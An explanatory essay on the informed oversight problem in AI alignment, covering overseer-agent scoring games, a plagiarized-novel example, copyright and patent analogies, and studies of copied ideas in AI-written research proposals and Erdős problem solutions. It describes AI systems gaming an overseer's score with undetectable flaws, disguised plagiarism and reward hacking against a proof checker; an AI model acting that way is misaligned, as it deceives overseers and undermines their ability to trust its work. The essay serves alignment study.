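# Thought experiments about undetectable flaws in AI outputs

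## The overseer, the agent and the score

The informed oversight problem is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It arises when an evaluator scores each piece of a system's work and training makes high-scoring work more likely. The system may know things about its work that the evaluator does not. The problem is how to score the system so that it still does its best by the standard the evaluator cares about, and not merely by the evaluator's impression.

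Scores of this kind matter because most useful work has no built-in measure of success. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but a program that writes essays or research plans needs its work judged. Language model developers now routinely use judgements from people or other AI systems in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward). Human judgements are expensive, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, and machine judgements can be brittle or exploitable.

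Even if the labels are free and come from a highly capable, well-meaning evaluator, the work can still have an undetectable flaw, which is a defect that makes the work worse but that the evaluator cannot find with the information and effort available. Since 2016, researchers have discussed this possibility mostly through small invented cases, such as a novel that may be a disguised copy or a picture that may hold a secret message. The cases share one set-up, and all of them are meant to counter the simple argument that a good enough evaluator should have nothing to worry about.

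### Where the examples came from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, started the discussion with two posts, "Adequate oversight" in February 2016 and "The informed oversight problem" in March. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), condensed the problem into *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a short article published under her username on Arbital, a website of explanations. The article credits both of Christiano's posts. That summer, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, made informed oversight one of eight topics on a new MIRI research agenda. It also contains the best-known versions of the novel and picture examples.

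These thought experiments were all written with a particular training method in mind. Nobody knows how to write down human values as a formula that a machine could maximize. Christiano's alternative was to build "approval-directed" agents, which take whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly. *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version that a programmer could start coding at once. In 99% of cases, the system carries out the action that a learning algorithm proposes. In the other 1%, a second algorithm decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator marks the proposal as good or bad, and can call on further AI assistants to help find faults. Training then pushes the first algorithm towards actions that the operator would mark as good if they reviewed them.

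Christiano lists several hopes that the plan depends on. One is that the algorithm cannot learn to find actions that are "ineffective but criticism-proof". An output with an undetectable flaw is such an action. If these outputs are common, high approval is no longer evidence of good work, and the method loses its main attraction. jessicat therefore calls the problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and to other approaches based on reinforcement learning.

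MIRI was also interested in informed oversight as a middle course between two extremes, according to *New paper*, its July 2016 post announcing the agenda. A system that does only what its users would have done is fairly safe but probably impossible to build efficiently. Strong safety guarantees are very hard to establish for a highly capable system that pursues goals on its own. Keeping a person in the loop to judge the system's work would avoid both problems, provided the person is able to judge it.

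Like the 2016 proposals, the training method in *MONA* (2025) depends on a judge. It rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The aim is to stop an agent from learning long schemes that the overseer does not understand. In exchange, the designers accept single-step reward hacking, in which one action earns a high reward without deserving it. The paper calls this kind easier to address, and it may be, but the informed oversight problem can arise with just one action and one score.

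### The training game

Christiano's March 2016 post reduces the situation to a two-player game. The agent, A, receives a task $x$ and produces an output $y$. The output has a true value, $U(x, y)$, which is how good it really is by the standard the overseer cares about, whether or not anyone can compute it. The overseer, B, examines the output and gives it a score, $B(x, y)$, as an estimate of the true value. The agent's reward is this score and does not depend directly on the true value. Training pushes the agent to make the reward as large as possible.

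Saying that the agent "knows" something is shorthand. Taylor and colleagues say that a system has beliefs about a subject if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and that it has goals if it optimizes some objective. The argument requires no more than this, so the agent need not want to deceive anyone. If flaws help the score and the overseer misses them, training that makes high-scoring outputs more frequent will also make flawed outputs more frequent.

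Christiano then assumes that the overseer is well-meaning, so it reports its honest estimate. He also assumes that it is more capable and better informed than the agent. These generous assumptions rule out the most obvious explanations for a flawed output getting a high score, which are that the overseer was careless or that a more capable agent outwitted it. The assumptions also have some practical basis, since Christiano hoped that a person working with many AI assistants could be more capable than the agent.

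### Why a better-informed overseer ought to be enough

"Adequate oversight" gives the reassuring argument that an agent seeking the highest possible score will try its best if the overseer knows everything the agent knows. The agent does not know in advance what the overseer will think, so it chooses the output with the highest expected score. The overseer scores each output with its best estimate of the true value. Because the overseer has already taken into account every reason the agent has for thinking an output good or bad, the agent has no grounds for expecting any score to be too high or too low. Its forecast of each score is therefore the same as its own estimate of the true value, so the output it expects to score highest is also the one it thinks is best.

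For perfect Bayesian reasoners this is a theorem. A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to everything it is unsure of and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. Write $I_A$ for what the agent knows and $I_B$ for what the overseer knows, and let both start from the same initial probabilities. The score is the overseer's expectation, $B(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[U(x,y) \mid I_B]$. If $I_B$ includes all of $I_A$, then for every output $y$

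$$\mathbb{E}[B(x,y) \mid I_A] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y) \mid I_B] \,\big|\, I_A\big] = \mathbb{E}[U(x,y) \mid I_A].$$

A reasoner's best forecast of a better-informed estimate is its own present estimate. Suppose the agent gives a bridge design a 60% chance of holding, while the overseer has seen the load test and knows whether it will hold. The overseer will score the design 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The agent has not seen the test, so it expects a score of 0.6, which matches its own estimate of the design's worth. The overseer's extra knowledge makes the agent's reward more uncertain but does not change the reward's expected value.

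The overseer does not need full knowledge. jessicat's condition is that the score be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent cannot predict whether the score will be too high or too low. Ignorance that both sides share does no harm. If neither can tell whether a storm will hit the bridge next year, the score may turn out badly wrong, but the agent cannot exploit the error. Errors are dangerous only if the agent can predict them and they differ between outputs. If the overseer overrates every output by the same two points, the ranking does not change, so the agent makes the same choice.

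### Logical facts

The weak point is the phrase "knows everything the agent knows". An overseer can know far more than the agent and still fail this condition by missing a single thing the agent knows. A chief accountant, for example, knows far more about a company than a junior clerk does, but may not know what the clerk found this morning in one particular file.

When the agent has evidence from the outside world that the overseer lacks, an obvious fix is to give the overseer a copy of everything the agent has read or observed. This does not help with logical facts, which follow from what is already known but which a reasoner learns only by doing a particular piece of reasoning or computation. For example, 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97. Anyone who knows arithmetic has all the information needed to find that out, but hardly anyone knows it before trying the divisions. Whether a proof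 contains a gap, or whether a program fails on some rare input, can also be a logical fact.

The perfect Bayesian model excludes such facts, which is why the reassuring argument looks so solid within it. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency*, a Bayesian "knows the consequences of all of its beliefs". Two such reasoners given the same evidence instantly reach the same conclusions. Real reasoners have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what their own beliefs imply. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) trace the observation that a coherent probability distribution requires logical omniscience back to at least Good in 1950. They also develop a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical conjectures and the results of long-running programs before anyone has settled them. Such a method helps an overseer to be reasonably uncertain, but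 it doesn't supply the particular fact that the agent happened to work out.

While deciding what to produce, the agent tries ideas, follows some of them up, and settles on an output because of something it found. The overseer considers the output afterwards in its own way, perhaps for much longer. jessicat describes the failure as one where the agent, while selecting its output, may think thoughts that the overseer does not.

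### A worked illustration

An overseer that thinks much more than the agent may still be unlikely to find the agent's reason for an action. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 1,000,000 lines of thought one could follow about a proposed action. The agent explores 100 of them and chooses the action because of something it found on one. The overseer explores 10,000. If the overseer's lines are in effect a random sample, the chance that they include that one is 1%. On average, only one of the agent's 100 lines will be among the overseer's 10,000.

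For an action picked at random, the overseer's 10,000 lines of thinking would give a far better estimate than the agent's 100. But the agent did not pick its action at random, and the one line that explains its choice is more useful for judging that action than thousands of lines unrelated to it.

The outcome depends on what the agent found. It may know a good reason for the action that the overseer missed, in which case the score is too low, or it may know that the overseer's estimate is too high. In one example, three plans each have a true value from 0 to 10. The overseer has a 1% chance of finding a plan's decisive line, and if it does, it scores the plan correctly.

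| Plan | True value | Score if the overseer misses the line | Expected score | Expected score if the agent can explain a merit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 7 | 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Hidden merit | 8 | 5 | 5.03 | 8.00 |
| Hidden flaw | 3 | 9 | 8.94 | 8.94 |

The plan with the hidden merit is the best of the three, but an agent that maximizes its expected score will pass it over. If the agent can explain the merit and the overseer can check the explanation, the plan's expected score rises from 5.03 to 8, so the agent gains by explaining. The plan with the hidden flaw has an expected score of 8.94 and a true value of 3, and explaining the flaw would only lower the score. The agent therefore still picks this plan, the worst of the three, even when it is allowed to explain.

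The overseer could allow for flaws it has not found by noticing that plans that look like this one often disappoint, and marking them all down. But the deduction applies equally to a sound plan that looks the same, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the sound one. A large enough deduction would make the agent avoid all such plans, including the good ones. In principle, the overseer could instead think more to find the flaw. The flawed plan loses to the plain one only if the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. In this example, the overseer would have to explore over 333,000 lines, more than 3,300 times the agent's effort.

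The most doubtful part of the illustration is the assumption of a random sample. Two competent reasoners will tend to follow the same promising leads, so their thoughts should overlap by more than 1%, maybe much more. Training has the opposite effect, because it keeps reducing the frequency of flaws the overseer catches and leaves the ones it misses. Which effect is larger will depend on the task, and we can't determine it from invented numbers. But the example does show that "a hundred times more thought" and "knows whatever the agent knows" are very different conditions, and that only the second supports the reassuring argument.

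### How this differs from costly feedback

Scalable oversight is a neighbouring problem with a similar name and a much larger literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced it with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designers want the robot to maximise how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its real reward on only a small fraction of occasions and has to learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward, and under what conditions.

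In this version, the real reward exists and someone can obtain it with enough effort, which considerably changes what the agent learns. Amodei and colleagues argue that a robot trained on occasional but reliable inspections would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because hiding it breaks the link between the user's pleased reaction and the real reward. Informed oversight concerns cases where inspection itself fails. The overseer uses its few hours well and still gives the flawed output a high score, so the agent has no trustworthy sample to learn from. Taylor and colleagues make much the same distinction, describing their problem as one of complex and potentially deceptive systems where feedback is "not necessarily expensive".

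The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In the illustration above, an overseer with unlimited time could explore all million lines and miss nothing, so one might call the problem one of effort after all. But producing a single score that way would take thousands of times the agent's own effort, and some of the later examples involve facts that no feasible amount of thought would recover. MIRI's chart of research topics joins the two names with a tilde, its sign for a sometimes very rough correspondence, and that seems about right.

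*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. This reverses Christiano's assumption, since the overseer is now the weaker party. In the paper's experiments, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on hard tasks than either the assistant or people working alone. The result is encouraging for weak overseers, but the researchers chose tasks on which human specialists succeed, so someone could always identify the right answer, which nobody on the overseer's side can do when a flaw is undetectable.

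Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions and report no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production. Their own concern is closer to the office robot example. AI systems now write most of the new code at leading labs, and the volume may overwhelm human reviewers long before any of the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. More reviewers would ease that shortage, but they still wouldn't have access to the specific line of thought that led the agent to its output.

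## The plagiarism example

The simplest example of an undetectable flaw is plagiarism in a good piece of writing. In Christiano's version, an AI system writes critical analyses for an overseer who wants original work. The system can earn a high score either by doing the analysis itself or by reusing one that a person has already written.

Taylor and colleagues moved the example to fiction. Their system learns from a corpus of human novels and then has to write new ones. It is quite a bit less intelligent, by many measures, than the person judging it, but it could plagiarize a novel, and the judge might have trouble finding out. The system might use a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds nothing, even though anyone who compared the two books side by side would easily see the copying.

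Taylor used a story-writing system again in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A system much smarter than its judge might manipulate or coerce the judge into giving a bad story a high score, while a less intelligent system might resort to plagiarism. The agent in this example is therefore too weak to outwit its overseer, so the example fairly tests the idea that a more capable overseer is enough.

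### One source against a whole library

A reader can judge most of a novel's qualities, such as its prose, plot and characters, by reading it, but its originality also depends on what is in every other book.

Suppose there are ten million novels in the world and carefully comparing two novels takes an hour. The agent can plagiarize with one book and a way of rewording it, but the overseer needs ten million hours, or about 125 working lifetimes of 80,000 hours each, to rule out plagiarism. If the novel is a copy and the overseer checks the existing novels in random order, it will find the source after about 60 lifetimes on average.

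Text search normally spares people this work. An index records where each phrase occurs, so looking up a sentence takes seconds even in an enormous library. Rewriting a book changes its phrases, so the search no longer finds a match. The rewritten book keeps the order of scenes and the relations between the characters, which a person notices but an ordinary index doesn't record. A search of every book therefore misses the copy, and the overseer can check very few books carefully enough to catch it.

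Better indexes could narrow this gap. A search tool that matched plots instead of phrases would catch the simple rewriting scheme that Taylor and colleagues describe. But the agent could then rewrite more deeply, and training would favour the rewrites the new tool missed, since the others would score badly. Whether the overseer could keep catching the plagiarism probably depends on how much the agent can rewrite a good novel before it stops being good.

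The overseer does not have to catch every copy to make copying unattractive. Say the agent's own novels earn 5 points out of 10, a reworded classic looks like a 9, and a copy that the overseer catches earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of catching it, copying pays when

$$9(1-p) > 5,$$

which means when $p$ is below 4/9, or about 44%. Heavier penalties reduce the detection rate that the overseer needs. With a score of −100 for a copy it catches, a rate of 4% is enough. But an overseer that spends 1,000 hours on careful comparisons, half a working year for a single novel, covers only one book in ten thousand. At that rate the penalty would have to be about 40,000 points on a ten-point scale, and a single false accusation would then outweigh thousands of good novels.

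A brilliant critic will detect more heavily disguised plagiarism, and a well-read one will recognize a plot taken from Jane Austen without searching. But when the source is obscure, neither skill is enough for the overseer to know which of ten million books to open, and an agent that learns from its scores will come to prefer obscure sources. As MIRI writes, detection "often requires scouring a larger pool of source texts".

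If the overseer knew the title of the source, it could make one comparison instead of ten million. The title is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone quickly verify that the output is bad. The agent has this certificate because it did the copying. If the overseer owns the whole library, the resemblance between the two books is also a logical fact, which it can learn only by making the right comparison. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system could submit a list of the works its story draws on, though a plagiarist would lose its score by submitting an honest one.

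Originality has no comparably short certificate. An agent that wrote its own novel can only hand in an empty list of copied sources, and a plagiarist can hand in the same list. Patent offices have a similar problem. According to Wikipedia's *Novelty (patent)*, no search can cover every publication, so a search can show that an invention is old but can never prove that it is new.

### Novelty and copying

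So far, "plagiarism" has covered two complaints about the novel, that it is not new and that the system took it from someone. These are usually true together, but the overseer would need different evidence to establish each.

Novelty is a relation between the output and the prior art, which is all the earlier work against which one measures newness. Write $P$ for the prior art, $s(y, p)$ for how similar the output $y$ is to an earlier work $p$, and $t$ for the level of similarity at which two works count as the same. The output is novel exactly when

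$$\max_{p \in P} s(y, p) < t.$$

The agent does not appear in this formula. Someone has to choose the measure of similarity and the threshold, which is not easy, and needs access to all of $P$. After that, an unlimited search can determine whether the output is novel, so the overseer's difficulty in checking novelty is entirely the effort the search requires.

Whether a text is plagiarized depends on how it was produced. Suppose two systems submit the same text, but one reworded an existing book and the other wrote it independently, without ever having encountered that book. The score $B(x, y)$ depends only on the task and the output, so both systems must get the same score. If the overseer values an independent text at 1 and a copy at 0, and believes that 90% of such texts are copies, its best estimate is 0.1. This is 0.1 too high for the system that copied and 0.9 too low for the one that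 didn't, and the overseer can't correct either error by thinking more about the text.

The true value in Christiano's game, $U(x, y)$, has the same problem because it depends only on the task and the output. With a fixed body of prior art, it can reflect a lack of novelty but not copying as such. An overseer who cares about copying needs a true value of the form $U(x, y, h)$, where $h$ is the history of the output, and some information about $h$. The overseer might, for instance, record what the agent reads or withhold certain books from it.

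This may matter little for a full-length novel, because nobody writes the same 100,000 words as someone else by chance, so a match is very strong evidence of copying. Coincidence is much more likely for a short tune, a few lines of code or the proof of a simple theorem, where there may be only a few good answers. It also matters what the overseer wants. A publisher worried about lawsuits cares about copying, while a mathematician who has asked for a new theorem will be disappointed by an old one even if the system rediscovered it independently.

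### Keats's ode and the patent office

Patent law and copyright law treat these two facts differently. The central test for a patent is novelty. Under *Section 2* of the UK's Manual of Patent Practice, an invention is new if it "does not form part of the state of the art". Earlier work defeats the claim even if the inventor had never heard of it.

American examiners apply a similar rule. According to *2128 “Printed Publications” as Prior Art*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual, an examiner need not show that anyone ever looked at a publicly accessible document. A document is publicly accessible if interested people with ordinary skill in the subject could find it with reasonable diligence. A doctoral thesis on the shelves of a university library can count as publicly accessible if the library has indexed it. In one case, a court held that theses on a chemistry library's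 shelves were not accessible to the public because the library had indexed them only by student name, on cards in a shoe box.

This limit makes the examiner's job easier than the overseer's. An inventor can lose a patent to a thesis they never saw, but only if someone could have located it. A novel-writing agent, however, could copy a novel as hard to find as those chemistry theses if that novel happened to be in its training data.

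Knowledge of earlier work can matter in patent law. The book chapter *Originality Requirement* explains that US law requires an invention to originate with the person who claims it, so nobody can patent something they merely learned from another inventor. An inventor who meets this requirement can still fail the separate novelty requirement.

Copyright infringement requires copying. In the classic example, from *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation*, the federal appeals judge Learned Hand (1936) imagined a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and by some magic composed it anew. That man would be an author, and he could copyright his poem and stop others from copying it, though they could still copy Keats's. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.*, O'Connor (1991) used a plainer version, in which two poets who know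 nothing of each other write identical poems. Neither poem is novel, but both are original in the legal sense.

All four combinations of novelty and copying are possible:

| | Not copied | Copied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New relative to the prior art | An ordinary original novel | A novel taken from a manuscript that its author never published |
| Not new | Keats's ode, composed again | A reworded version of a published novel |

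An overseer that could search every published book would catch both entries in the bottom row but miss the stolen manuscript. It would also punish the second author of the ode, which is fair only if the overseer wanted something new, not just honest work.

The difference also affects what a defendant has to prove. According to a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, a patent defendant only has to show that the plaintiff's invention was not new, even if the defendant blatantly copied the plaintiff's published patent. A copyright defendant making the same argument has to show that the disputed elements existed elsewhere and that the defendant got them from there.

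### How courts infer copying

Courts have had to work out how to establish past copying from the evidence that remains. *Sheldon* illustrates this well because the film-makers had done roughly what Taylor's novel-writing system does. The plaintiffs had written a play, *Dishonored Lady*, loosely based on the 1857 trial of Madeleine Smith, a young Glasgow woman accused of poisoning her lover. MGM tried to buy the rights, which the plaintiffs at one point offered for $30,000, but the negotiations failed. MGM then bought a novel based on the same trial and made a film, *Letty Lynton*. The four people who prepared the film swore that they had not used the play, although all of them had seen it.

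Hand compared the works scene by scene and looked for details that appeared in both the play and the film but not in the trial or the novel. In both, the lover is South American, sings a Gaucho song, and dies of strychnine instead of the arsenic in the earlier accounts. The heroine then escapes because a man falsely declares that she spent the night with him. Hand concluded that the film-makers had taken substantial parts of the play. A search for shared dialogue would not have settled the question, because, as he noted, a play can be pirated without its dialogue.

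Courts still reason in this way. Lee (2025) explains in *Woodland v. Hill* that direct evidence of copying is rarely available, so plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities suggest copying. *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, adds that a striking similarity can be enough without proof of access. Either showing raises a presumption of copying, which the defendant can rebut by proving independent creation.

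In *Woodland*, a model named Rodney Woodland accused the musician Lil Nas X of copying twelve photographs from Instagram. The photographs had received between 8 and 75 "likes" each, on a platform with over a billion users. Lee found no plausible reason to think that the musician had seen them, and warned against confusing availability with access. Woodland argued that so many similar pictures must mean something. The court replied that a large number of resemblances does not show that the defendant saw any of the originals. (It also found the photographs not similar enough.)

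Asking whether an author had access to a book helps rule out coincidental resemblances. Suppose two independently written novels resemble each other to some suspicious degree one time in a million. An overseer that compared an honest novel with all ten million books in the library would expect about ten suspicious matches. A court can discard most of these coincidences, because a human author has read only a tiny fraction of the library. An AI system trained on the entire library has had access to every book, so access no longer separates copies from coincidences. The overseer then has to look for much closer resemblances, which a copyist can avoid by rewriting more.

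Courts also have the advantage of not having to search for the copied work. In every one of these cases, a plaintiff recognized their own work and brought it to the judge. Hand could compare the play and the film side by side, which Taylor and colleagues call easy. The overseer of a novel-writing system has to score each book when it arrives, long before an aggrieved author is likely to come forward, and if the source is obscure, its author may never do so.

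### Planted entries

People who expect others to copy their work can make copying detectable by planting false information in it. Two people who compile a telephone directory independently should end up with many of the same correct listings, but they will not both invent the same nonexistent subscriber.

This happened in *Feist*. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had refused to license its listings to Feist, which published a directory for a larger area. Feist used them anyway and hired people to check them. According to O'Connor, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, and four of those were fictitious entries that Rural had inserted to detect copying. Those four were nearly conclusive evidence of copying, while the other 1,305 were weak evidence because Feist could in principle have found those real subscribers itself. Rural still lost the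 case, because the names and numbers were facts that anyone may copy.

In February 2011, Google revealed that it had tried the same method on a competitor, Microsoft's Bing. Its engineers had invented about 100 search queries that no one was likely to type, such as "hiybbprqag", and put an unrelated page at the top of Google's results for each, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*. For "hiybbprqag", the page was a theatre's seating chart. eWeek's *Microsoft's Bing is Copying Google Web-Search Results* reports that seven to nine of the planted results had appeared on Bing a few weeks later.

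In a blog post quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft* (2011), Microsoft senior vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote, "We do not copy results from any of our competitors." Google and Microsoft may have been describing the same process. Fortune's *Google catches Bing in a sting* (2011) explains that Microsoft's browser toolbar recorded which results people chose on Google and uploaded this data for use in Bing. Google's planted pages could therefore reach Bing through users' clicks without any Microsoft engineer deciding to take them.

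Reddit has since used the method on an AI company. In its *Complaint* (2025) against Perplexity and three data-scraping services, Reddit alleges that it used "the digital equivalent of marked bills" to trace its data. According to Futurism's *Perplexity caught breaking rules*, Reddit put up a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and Perplexity's answer engine showed the contents within hours. In Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, Perplexity's spokesperson called the company's approach "principled and responsible" and promised to fight for free access to public knowledge, but her statement did not address the test post.

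Planted entries are consistent with the point about identical texts. In principle, a stranger could still invent the same nonexistent subscriber, and nobody could tell from the text alone whether the entry was copied or invented independently. But a false entry makes that coincidence so unlikely that nobody needs to consider it. Using the entry to detect copying also requires information from outside the text, because someone has to know that the entry is false.

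For the overseer, the method has serious gaps. Over 90 of Google's 100 planted results never appeared on Bing, so a trap that catches nothing is poor evidence of honesty. The owner of the source has to set the trap before the copying, and it is too late to do that for the millions of novels that already exist. A false telephone listing survives copying because the copyist believes it and has a reason to keep it, but a novelist's planted phrase can disappear the first time the copyist rewords it. A planted plot detail would last longer. The Gaucho song in *Dishonored Lady* worked rather like a planted entry, although it presumably wasn't meant as one.

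### From novels to other work

The example gives good support to the modest claim that some bad outputs are easier to make than to detect, and that a more capable overseer does not necessarily change that. One clear case is enough to refute the view that greater capability always makes an overseer adequate.

It is harder to say how much this matters. A copied novel wrongs the original author and may waste a reader's money, but one can reasonably reply that nobody urgently needs original fiction from machines. Taylor's stories were meant to stand in for more important work, and MIRI gives plans for curing cancer as the real-life equivalent. But copying is hardly a flaw in such a plan, since a cure taken from an overlooked paper would save as many patients as a new one. The difference in difficulty between plagiarizing and detecting plagiarism would carry over only if cancer plans can have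 some other flaw that takes an enormous search to find. They may well have such flaws, but the plagiarism example gives no evidence that they do.

The example also does not require an agent that intends to deceive. A system may reproduce passages from its training data, with more or less rewording, for no particular reason. If the overseer's text search catches only word-for-word copies, training will leave the reworded ones, whether or not the system knows about the search. People can also copy without intending to deceive. Hand held MGM liable but saw no need to accuse its witnesses of perjury, since with so many sources before them they might "quite honestly forget what they took".

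## Untraced copying in AI-written research and mathematics

AI systems now write research proposals and mathematical proofs, so people can check real work for the copying that Taylor and colleagues imagined. People have found many old ideas presented as new in this work, but it is much harder to tell how often the system copied them rather than arriving at them independently.

### Experts told to expect plagiarism

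In 2024, Si and colleagues asked specialists to score a shuffled set of research proposals, some by people and some by a large language model, for novelty, excitement and feasibility. The specialists had no reason to suspect plagiarism, and they rated the model's proposals as more novel than the human ones. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (February 2025), Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts in natural language processing to presume that AI-written documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources.

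The experts rated 50 documents. Of these, 36 were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' program, three on each of twelve topics that the experts had named as their specialties. The other 14 were showcase examples that earlier researchers had published, four from Si and colleagues' study and ten by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by authors of the source |
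| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match | 16 | |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 | |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Whenever an expert gave one of these scores, they wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on the reply. Twelve documents, or 24%, still counted as plagiarism after this check. Another six remain unconfirmed because the source's authors were unreachable, and including them gives 36%.

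The published counts imply that authors replied about 18 documents and that their replies lowered six scores to below 4. So a third of the accusations failed when someone who knew the source well checked them. If the unconfirmed accusations failed at the same rate, the total would be about 32%. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling people to presume plagiarism may bias them towards finding it.

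One confirmed 5, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was a showpiece in Si and colleagues' study. It proposes a way to measure how unsure a language model is, but follows a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues component by component under new names, such as "resonance graph" for the original's weighted adjacency matrix. Si and colleagues' reviewers had not noticed the copying, which is very close to the rewriting scheme in the plagiarism example.

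Gupta and Pruthi's suggestion that the model may have learned to disguise existing work goes further than the evidence. A model that had absorbed the structure of Lin and colleagues' method and described it in new words would produce the same document without having learned to disguise it.

They also think 24% is probably a lower bound, since the experts had limited time to search. This seems likely to me as a bound on unoriginal work, though perhaps not on copying, because a close match could be a rediscovery.

 

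The share of copies the experts caught is unknown, because the study did not mix known copies into the proposals and count how many they found. If experts catch half of all copies, the confirmed rate of 24% implies a true rate of 48%, and if they catch four in five, it implies 30%. The study also has no human-written proposals for comparison, so it is unclear how often an equally suspicious reader would give ordinary research a 4 or 5.

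### How the detectors did

Gupta and Pruthi did test software on known copies. They took 480 published papers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each as a new proposal, paraphrased to avoid detection. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the proposals for the experts, refused to plagiarize.) They asked both models to spot the plagiarism under three conditions.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
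| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for academic papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The first row supports Taylor and colleagues' claim that copying is easy to see with the two texts side by side. Most of the failures in the second row come from the search, which often didn't find the right paper. Every item in the test was a copy, so the test measures detection rates but not the rate of false accusations.

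Two specialized tools did worse. OpenScholar searches 45 million papers by meaning as well as by keyword, and Turnitin is a commercial plagiarism checker. Neither caught any of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. On the documents that the experts had caught and the authors had confirmed, OpenScholar listed the true source once and Turnitin never did.

These deliberate copies were an easy test because each came from a single paper. The program that wrote the experts' proposals had its own filter, which searched for similar papers and had a language model compare the closest ten with the proposal. It rejected only about 1% of proposals. About a fifth of the new proposals that passed it (seven of 36) were confirmed copies. If that share is typical, the filter caught at most one copy in twenty. In the earlier example of the reworded classic, copying was worthwhile at any detection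 rate below 44%.

### Old answers to open problems

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because experts can usually agree on whether two proofs are the same. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the database marked as open in December 2025. In practice, "open" means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

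Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of those 63, 13 solved the problem Erdős had intended, while the other 50 answered a different reading of it, often a trivial one.

In the version of February 5, 2026, four of the 13 are apparently new and nine were already in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution to five of the nine. For the other four, it wrote a solution and people later found an earlier one. The team had once counted as many as nine new solutions, and counted five when the paper first appeared. Every reduction came from checking the literature, and none from a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues describe the literature search as the longest and hardest step of the project. They find it plausible that people also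 discovered the four apparently new results years ago but never thought them worth publishing.

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source. Their most likely example is Erdős problem 1089, about how many points one can place in a high-dimensional space before there must be a given number of different distances between them. Bannai and Bannai had settled it in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. In its recorded reasoning, the AI system Aletheia never opened that paper but mentioned its sequel many times. Feng and colleagues call this "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism, although it still counts as an independent rediscovery by their definitions.

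Problem 935, the one that moved between versions, shows the opposite. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's construction matched one he had posted on the page of a nearly identical problem on November 20, 2025. The team checked the logs and found that the agent had not visited the page. The comment was also posted after the model's training cutoff. The solution was not new, but van Doorn's comment cannot have been its source, so the case resembles that of someone who composes Keats's ode again without having known it.

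Courts ask whether a defendant had access to the earlier work. For a model, the training cutoff date can settle this only if the source is recent. For older sources, the logs show what the agent looked up while working but not what it absorbed in training. Even for problem 935, both solutions may derive from an older text, since the paper describes the argument as well known to experts and about as hard as a graduate exercise.

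### What a proof checker settles

A human referee could easily miss a subtle gap in a 200-page argument. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is certified correct, which saves the overseer a great deal of work.

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement without access to the prior literature or the proof's history, so it accepts a proof copied from a 1981 paper as readily as a new one. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem; 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers did not address the intended problem. If an agent were rewarded whenever Lean accepted its solution to a problem marked as open, it would receive the full reward for rewording a forgotten solution.

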